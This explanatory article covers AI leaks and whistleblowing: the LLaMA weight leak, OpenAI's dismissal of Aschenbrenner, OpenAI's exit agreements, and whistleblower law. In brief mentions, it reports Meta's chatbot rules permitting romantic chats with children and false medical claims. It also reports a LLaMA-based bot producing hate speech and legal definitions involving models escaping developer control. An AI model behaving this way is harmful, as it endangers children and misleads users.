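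Meta probably didn't want the weights to leak, but knew they might and thought the benefits of sharing them were worth the risk. The senators hinted that Meta didn't much mind the leak. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. If Meta didn't mind, the leak would fall somewhere between a true leak and a plant, in Pozen's terms. Meta did benefit from the attention, and it was calm in public. But it quickly closed the download link and was still sending takedown notices more than two weeks later, which it had little reason to do if it wanted the weights to spread.

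### Did the leak do good or harm?

Even Hawley and Blumenthal acknowledged in their letter that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models and help fix them, and that closed models may leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. Di Ferrante likewise told The Verge that open systems help to prevent a monopoly.

Programmers and researchers quickly began running and adapting LLaMA. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*. On 10 March another programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, free software for running the models on ordinary computers. Researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca.

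Some of this would have happened without the leak, since Meta had intended to give researchers the weights. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta. Hobbyists and small developers gained the most from the leak, because they might not have qualified for access or might have waited weeks for it.

Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge after the leak that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release makes it harder for people to release anything. Her lab builds open models itself, so she was not arguing for secrecy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought the leak had left Meta with the worst outcome. He told CyberScoop that the model remained fairly closed to the general public but was available to "every malicious actor that seeks it out".

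The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about the largely unknown capabilities of such models. He wrote that every widely distributed one adds to the chance that somebody will discover something truly dangerous.

There was little early evidence of misuse. Within days of the leak, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers who study AI's effects, observed that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models but that there didn't seem to be any documented cases. It was too early to tell much about LLaMA. Three months later, the senators offered only two examples. Someone had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which may have deceived some people. Stanford had also taken down its demonstration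 of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers, but this was a flaw in the demonstration rather than abuse by a user.

Use by extremists is more worrying. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, wrote that the leak had let far-right 4chan users develop chatbots that could help radicalize people. One chatbot from that community, nicknamed BasedGPT, produced hate speech when prompted to. But its creator, Alfredo Ortega, said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, he got the model through Meta's approval process and could have built the chatbot without the leak.

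Few cases of misuse are known, but that is only weak evidence that misuse was rare. If a fraudster used LLaMA on a home computer to write emails, Meta and the victims would be unlikely to find out which model wrote them. Presser's comparison with GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, is a better argument for staying calm. People had also warned about GPT-2 in 2019, and four years later it had not caused widespread harm. Presser accepted that such models might become dangerous within ten years, so his argument applies to the models of 2023 but not to much stronger ones.

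On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, Meta released Llama 2, which was open to almost anyone. After that, people who wanted a model of this kind had little need for the leaked one. The leak therefore mostly brought wide access forward by those months, which limits how much good or harm it could have done, unless it also influenced Meta's decision to open Llama 2.

### Meta's policy from Llama 2 to Muse

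Meta released Llama 2 with full weights and a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The licence banned some uses and required the very largest companies to ask permission. Meta did the same with Llama 3 in 2024, including a version with 405 billion parameters, and with Llama 4 in April 2025.

Once Meta made the weights public, they could no longer leak, but Meta still could not control how people used them. In 2024, press reports described a military tool that researchers at a Chinese army academy had built using Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorized because the licence prohibited it, but it had no way to disable the researchers' copy.

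In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes as a closed model and a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than its paid rivals because, apart from a few partners with early API access, outsiders could use it only in Meta's own products. *Life After Llama* reports that the change worried developers who had built their projects on Llama. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

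Meta did so within months. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the 10 August release of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running on a user's own machine, under a licence that permits commercial use. Around the same time, Zuckerberg published an essay that called a balance of power "the foundation of safety", according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, more than twelve times the size of the largest model in the 2023 leak. At half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 408 GB, which still fits on a cheap portable drive.

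*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, so the company again has weights that someone could leak. In 2023, the senators had asked whether Meta had guidelines for deciding when a model was too capable to make public. Withholding Muse Wonder looks like the result of such guidelines, but a company that wanted to charge for its best product would do the same.

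### A Mistral model and a Google memo

In January 2024 a model made by Mistral, a French AI company, leaked. Like Meta, Mistral had no way to recall the copies. Such a leak may hurt a smaller company more than it hurt Meta. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could afford to give a model away, but a company that depends on selling access to its models loses part of what it sells.

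In May 2023 a memo leaked in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. One reason the engineer gave was that outside developers had quickly improved on LLaMA after its weights leaked.

Google couldn't recall the memo any more than Meta could recall its weights, but the memo gave nobody a new capability. A rival who read it learned what one engineer thought of Google's position. That might embarrass Google or help the rival plan, but the rival would still have had to build its own models. The public arguably gained from reading an insider's disagreement with what companies were then telling governments and investors about how hard their models would be to match. But readers who took one engineer's opinion for Google's official view gave it too much weight.

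## April 2024: OpenAI dismisses two researchers for alleged leaking

In April 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, but could not say what they were accused of leaking. After the LLaMA leak, by contrast, the leaked material was public but nobody outside Meta knew who had released it. Aschenbrenner has since given a detailed account of his dismissal, parts of which OpenAI disputes. Izmailov does not seem to have discussed his in public.

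### The board crisis and the Q* reports

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying it no longer had faith in him. More than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and Altman returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, helped remove Altman and then apologized, as Hetzner (2024) recounts in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. Some of the case against Altman came from staff. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Sutskever and others at OpenAI had compiled memos about his alleged deceptions.

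That same week, Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story was about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. One source said researchers were very optimistic because the new model could solve certain maths problems at the level of grade-school students.

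Reuters based the link between the letter and Altman's firing on two anonymous sources. It had not seen the letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no reply from the staff who wrote to the board. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to employees from Mira Murati, a senior executive. A company spokesperson said Murati had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

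When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he replied, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak", which BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* quotes in context. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q project* treats this as indirect confirmation, since he could easily have denied an invented story. It is reasonable to infer that the project existed, but Altman didn't confirm that Q* was dangerous or that it had anything to do with his firing.

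Writing the letter to OpenAI's board was whistleblowing, but someone also leaked the matter to Reuters. Nobody has shown that the same people did both, so those who wrote the letter may have kept the matter inside OpenAI.

By the following spring, Futurism reported, Altman had admitted in a podcast interview that OpenAI was leaky, though he still wouldn't discuss Q*. He regained his seat on the board in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the events of November (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). The leaks gave OpenAI's managers an ordinary reason to look for leakers that spring. They may also have wondered which employees had supported the attempt to remove Altman.

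### The first reports

The Information first reported the dismissals, citing a single source. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and The Information described Aschenbrenner as Sutskever's ally. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says the dismissals followed an internal investigation, citing The Information.

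Other outlets guessed at the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaking* suggested a link to Q*, reasoning that it was OpenAI's only recent major leak and that the two men's work fitted it. No evidence has emerged to support this. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* said both were fired for leaking to journalists and credited the claim to The Information, which had written that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner's own account doesn't involve a journalist.

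### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his version in June 2024 to a friend, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who published the conversation as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy that he had done so, apparently because the board had pressed them about security.

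The human resources department (HR) then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said an HR representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

In spring 2024, he was called to a conversation with a lawyer that quickly became hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AGI, how much security it needed and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI also spoke to some of his colleagues and went through his files and messages. It then fired him.

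The alleged leak was a document of ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had written it in about a day in 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, and had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said people at OpenAI did this all the time. He had first checked the document for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still linked to some internal slides, but the outside researchers couldn't open them.

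When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a passage on "planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness". This is his summary from memory, so the original wording may have differed. He replied that OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year horizon, and that Altman said such things in public all the time.

Aschenbrenner is right that the horizon was public. Hetzner mentions OpenAI's goal of achieving superalignment within four years of July 2023, or by mid-2027, and anyone could infer from it that the company thought very powerful systems might arrive around then. Still, a public deadline for a research problem is not quite the same as an internal planning date for AGI. His reply also addresses only the dates. Outsiders might have learned from the words about preparedness that OpenAI had set no schedule for its safety measures,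 which would be more embarrassing for the company than the dates and perhaps more useful for the public to know. Or the line may have been Aschenbrenner's own proposal, in which case it disclosed only his plans.

He said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document. It objected to how he engaged on policy too, citing conversations with outsiders, including somebody at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. By his account, the company had also found a private message on the subject that he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier.

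Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the staff letter during the board crisis. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* describes the letter as calling for Altman's return. He told Patel that he thought the board should probably resign, but that the letter should have called for an independent board to replace it. He had also pressed managers to keep OpenAI's public commitments and questioned whether it should build AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. He said it would have been reasonable for the company to tell him that they disagreed and should part ways.

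There are reasons to believe his account, but he also had reasons to embellish it. He said he turned down equity worth nearly a million dollars because accepting it meant signing an agreement that would have restricted what he could say. OpenAI dropped those exit terms for other staff after a public outcry. He also volunteered unflattering details, such as forgetting who had the document. But the interview came out the same day as his long essay, which argued partly that AI labs were failing to protect their secrets from China, and he was launching an investment firm. A story about OpenAI punishing him for that warning could help him promote both the essay and the firm.

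### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer in June. According to Futurism, OpenAI told Business Insider that it shared Aschenbrenner's commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with how he had described its work.

In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work (*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because no information about customers or partners had been stolen, and they did not tell the FBI because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government.

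OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Bourgeois said OpenAI shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. These included his descriptions of its security, notably of the 2023 intrusion, which Bourgeois said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

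Aschenbrenner said the security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, and the Times took him to mean the early-2023 intrusion. But if OpenAI dealt with that intrusion before he joined, he can't have written an internal memo weeks before it. OpenAI's timeline is plausible. When it fired him, he had not quite reached his equity "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, usually after one year, which suggests that he started no earlier than spring 2023.

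Aschenbrenner may have mixed up the order of events, or he may have meant a different incident. A footnote to Patel's transcript withdraws an earlier link because it concerned an incident other than the one Aschenbrenner meant, and it provides no replacement. If he meant a different incident, OpenAI's remarks about the intrusion don't address his complaint.

OpenAI's denial also does not fully address Aschenbrenner's account. He said the company told him that his earlier warning over the memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". He did not claim that it fired him simply for worrying about security. Both sides might be honest if OpenAI believes it warned him only for taking his concerns to board members over his managers' heads, and not for the concerns themselves. But if that warning led OpenAI to fire him rather than warn him again, the memo still contributed to his firing. In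 its statement to the Times, OpenAI did not deny that it had warned him or asked about his loyalty, and it did not say what had led to his separation.

### What is missing about Izmailov

These details concern Aschenbrenner and may not apply to Izmailov. Nobody has published what Izmailov allegedly disclosed, to whom, or whether it was connected to Aschenbrenner's document. Aschenbrenner did not mention him when describing the firing to Patel, and OpenAI's statement to the Times concerned only Aschenbrenner. OpenAI may have dismissed both men after one investigation into a single disclosure, or for unrelated reasons at about the same time. Izmailov lists his research at OpenAI on his web page, *Pavel Izmailov*, but doesn't mention how he left.

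### A mistake, an unclear rule or a pretext

Aschenbrenner may have been careless. He decided for himself what was sensitive. He removed the reference to the cluster, which shows he knew that parts of the document should stay inside OpenAI, but he could have missed another. Some former colleagues also thought he was careless with secrets. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that several researchers described a holiday party where he told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) OpenAI had. Two of them said they had overheard the remark. Representatives of both men denied the exchange, and Goldman notes that it had nothing to do with the dismissal.

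But carelessness doesn't explain the dismissal very well. The document was more than six months old, and OpenAI apparently learned that Aschenbrenner had shared it only by searching his files. The company has never publicly claimed that the disclosure did damage. If his account of the conversation is right, OpenAI thought that sharing the document would by itself have deserved only a warning.

Aschenbrenner may instead have followed normal practice and broken a rule that nobody had made clear. He shared the document from his work account and did not try to hide it. If researchers regularly sent ideas to outsiders and managers let them, he had implicit permission. But the evidence for this practice comes from Aschenbrenner himself. He said that a few dozen former colleagues had called the firing insane, but they may have heard only his side, and people who thought he deserved it were less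 likely to tell him so. A practice of sharing safety ideas also might not have extended to the company's planning dates. OpenAI and its researchers were still arguing over what staff could share when the company fired three more of them in October 2026, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The best evidence that the leaking allegation was a pretext is the order of events. Aschenbrenner says the lawyer asked about his opinions and loyalty before OpenAI searched his files and found the document. A search through a year of anyone's messages will probably find something that breaks a confidentiality rule. OpenAI had already disciplined him over the memo, and he had declined to sign the staff letter. In June 2024, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* that, if Aschenbrenner's statements were true, OpenAI appeared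 to have fired him in retaliation for whistleblowing. Mowshowitz had seen no denials at the time. OpenAI gave its statement to the Times a month later.

There are innocent explanations for some of this. Someone had leaked to Reuters during the board crisis, so an investigator looking for the source would naturally ask what Aschenbrenner was doing then. A question about loyalty might have been a clumsy way to find out whether he had a motive. Refusing to sign the letter didn't by itself lead to dismissal, since Leike had also refused and stayed until he resigned in May. OpenAI had also promoted Aschenbrenner only a few months before firing him, which would be odd if it already wanted him gone. However, Sutskever had supported the promotion, and he had barely been visible since the board crisis.

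The most likely explanation is that the rule was unclear and OpenAI wanted Aschenbrenner to leave. When a company's rules are vague and many people bend them, it can enforce them strictly against someone it finds difficult, so it seldom needs to invent an offence. This could have happened without bad faith, since managers who already distrusted him may have seen a breach in a document they would have overlooked from someone else. But this explanation relies heavily on Aschenbrenner's account, and OpenAI's full account might change it.

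If the earlier warning happened as Aschenbrenner described, it is the hardest part of OpenAI's conduct to defend. Patel pointed out that a company might object to an employee going outside the chain of command. But the board's job was to oversee the managers, and it could hardly do that if they punished people for telling it about security weaknesses. Sending the memo to board members was not a leak, and Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's leaking allegation concerned only the planning document.

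OpenAI has not published the evidence that could help settle the matter. Its internal record of the investigation would help most, if it included reasons, written down at the time, for opening the inquiry and for the dismissal. If the inquiry began with evidence that confidential material had reached outsiders, and the final decision didn't mention the memo, the pretext theory would lose most of its support. OpenAI's denial would look very weak if the inquiry began with complaints about Aschenbrenner's views, or if OpenAI treated the warning as decisive. The planning document could show how sensitive the disputed line was, but not why the company went looking for it. Judging whether Aschenbrenner was careless or the rule was unclear would also require OpenAI's 2023 policy on sharing documents with outsiders and some idea of how it treated others who did the same.

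### What the two men did next

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, circulated widely among investors and national security officials. He launched a hedge fund with the same name, which bets on companies likely to benefit from AI. By October 2025, it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman, who also reports that the fund launched so quickly that some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing it while still at OpenAI. In July 2026, losses on bets with borrowed money nearly destroyed the fund. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund's return the next month with a $400 million bet. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September.

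Izmailov went on to work briefly at xAI and then at Anthropic, both rivals of OpenAI. At Anthropic he contributed to the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. His web page lists an assistant professorship at New York University starting in autumn 2025. xAI and Anthropic both hired him after the press had named him as an alleged leaker, even though they had secrets of their own to protect. They may have known more about the case than the public does, or wanted his skills enough to take the risk.

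## 2024 to 2026: documents leaked to journalists, and legal protection for whistleblowers

Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024, about a month after the press reported his dismissal, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox published the terms of these agreements, and OpenAI dropped them within days. In August 2025, another leak led Meta to cut passages from its rules for chatbots. Neither leak gave away anything that a rival or a criminal could use, yet US law gives little protection to an employee who takes such documents to a journalist.

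### OpenAI's exit agreements

At the time, OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Employees earned the units gradually, and units they had already earned were called "vested". Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could turn their units into cash only when it arranged a sale.

The exit papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release giving up legal claims against OpenAI, or lose their vested units. The release came with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company, even with information already public. According to Piper, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the ban lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who signed and later broke the terms could also lose their units.

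A contract normally requires each side to give something. OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned in return for lifelong silence, so a court might well have refused to enforce the deal, but employees could find out only by risking the equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Altman responded the day after Piper's first story, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

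The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel the units over a critical interview. The interview then has an expected cost of $200,000, and most people would stay quiet.

It is less clear whether Altman knew. Piper's second story, on 22 May, drew on leaked documents and unnamed former employees. The documents included incorporation papers for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. Piper wrote that they gave the company almost unlimited power to take back units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested he did know. His signature shows that he approved the papers but not that he read every clause, and chief executives sign many long documents. It is much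 harder to believe that OpenAI's other leaders didn't know. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition.

The day after the second story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so. It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, and it removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. They credit media coverage for OpenAI's retreat and write that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

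Piper's sources haven't come forward, so their motives are uncertain. They may have wanted to speak freely about safety, to secure their own money, or both. Either way, publishing the papers seems to have harmed no one except OpenAI, which had to give up its threat. OpenAI said it had never meant to carry out the threat.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, about 200 pages long, set out which answers from its chatbots were acceptable. Reuters obtained the document and reported its contents on 14 August 2025. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, generate false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are "dumber than white people".

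eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that one section of the document covered users who describe themselves as children. It listed as acceptable an answer that called a child's body "a work of art". The document noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it set the limits of what Meta would let its chatbots say.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent it questions, and before the story appeared, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. It told Reuters that it had not revised some other passages the reporters had asked about. Two weeks after the story, it told the news site TechCrunch that it would also train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them.

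Meta called the passages about children an error. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the company that including them at all was "inexplicable." Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so the error can't have been one person's carelessness. Reviewers should have read the section about children most carefully, even if they skimmed the rest of the 200-page document.

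The approvals may also explain why the source went to a reporter, since an internal complaint would probably have gone to a department that had already approved the rules. But the source may have complained internally first, or may have had a different reason, such as a grudge. Nobody has publicly identified the source.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after Piper's second story, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, worked or had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists complaints including poor oversight, the influence of profit and the suppression of dissent inside the companies.

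The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested money.
- Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let current and former staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
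- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An accountant who finds false invoices can point to a law against fraud. In 2024, a researcher who thought a company was training a model it could not control would have struggled to name a law the company was breaking, and so would have had weaker protection than the accountant, even though the danger might have been greater.

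In response to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed out that it had an anonymous hotline for staff and a safety committee that included board members.

The companies also argue that confidentiality protects security. This is a strong argument for withholding model weights and details of how to get around a model's safeguards. Even informal staff discussions can be worth stealing, as the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI showed, and an employee who publishes a warning may not know which details would help an attacker. But the argument hardly applies to exit agreements or to rules about chatbots flirting with children. A company that cites security to justify all its secrecy gives people reason to doubt it when the danger is real.

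The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to decide whether the other processes have failed. If each employee decides alone, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the most alarmed person in the company determines what gets out. The signatories reduced this problem by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. If that process includes an independent organisation, employees can get an outside opinion, which confidentiality normally prevents. The signatories thought staff should remain free to report concerns to the public until their company provides such a process.

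### What the companies promise in writing

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy later in 2024. Staff can report to managers, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous hotline. The company promises not to retaliate and confirms that confidentiality agreements do not stop anyone from reporting to a government agency.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The company had admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements contained such terms.

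Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation against people who report misconduct but isn't specific to AI. Many of them work in London, where the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives them stronger protection than the code does. It covers workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law.

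As written, Anthropic's promise is the only one of the three that directly addresses public criticism of a company's safety. OpenAI's policy gives more detail about where to take a complaint, but it mostly directs people to managers or government. None of them gives employees a general right to show confidential material to a journalist or an outside researcher.

A company also interprets its own policy and can change it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on them to do so. In October 2026, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Such a promise would matter less if a statute already protected those people.

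### California's SB 53

California has such a statute, though a narrow one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An employee must meet three conditions to be protected.

California's law protects "covered employees". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but a product engineer who discovers the same danger by chance probably would not.

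One of the two grounds for protection is that the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

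SB 53 also protects employees who report what they believe is a violation of the act itself. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who sees the company ignoring its framework can report that without having to predict 50 deaths or injuries.

The employee may report the problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The list doesn't include journalists, outside researchers or the public.

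An employee who meets these conditions needs reasonable cause for the report but doesn't have to be right. Frontier developers may not use a contract to prevent the report or punish the employee for making it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This removes much of the advantage American employers get from at-will employment.

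Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these developers must update the reporting employee on the investigation every month and give officers and directors a summary of reports every quarter. One unsympathetic manager therefore can't easily block a complaint. CalMatters' digest of the bill notes that an employee who sues successfully can also recover legal fees.

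Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell workers about their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Safety researchers with serious warnings did gain real protection, so "illusion" is too strong in their case. The word is about right for most other employees, who may see notices about whistleblowing at work without realising that the new protection doesn't cover them.

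The high threshold leaves out serious harms. If a tester believed that a model's medical advice would kill 40 people, SB 53 would protect the report only if the company was also violating its framework or another part of the Act. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report suspected violations of other laws, but bad medical advice may not violate any. Sayidali and colleagues say that most other states also protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception.

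SB 53 would not have protected the sources of either leak, because they gave the documents to reporters and because neither OpenAI's exit agreements nor Meta's rules concerned a catastrophic risk. However, the law now forbids a company from using an agreement like OpenAI's to stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying warning to the attorney general.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, people who reported them had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless another part of EU law protected them. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on the same date, according to the European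 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office runs an online tool through which people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists it alongside a separate complaint form that anyone can use. The AI Office should tell a whistleblower within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done.

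Like most American whistleblower laws, the directive protects reports of legal breaches, but not reports of dangers that break no law. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect some dangers. The Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the models and report serious incidents. An employee who believes that a company is neglecting a severe risk can therefore often identify a legal duty it has broken.

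The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, which SB 53 does not. In general, the person must first have reported to the authorities and received no appropriate response in time. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities would not deal with the breach or could not protect them. This resembles the fourth principle in the Right to Warn letter, except that under the directive a court decides afterwards whether the other processes had failed.

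National laws implement the directive and mainly protect people who work in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but would probably have trouble using the directive to challenge a dismissal in California.

### Bills in Congress

No federal whistleblower law covers the whole private sector. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. Private-sector laws generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

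Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It would apply the substantial-and-specific standard to AI companies and extend it to dangers to national security. Employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and twice the pay they had lost. To be protected, they would not have to predict more than 50 casualties or, as SB 53 requires, have a job in safety.

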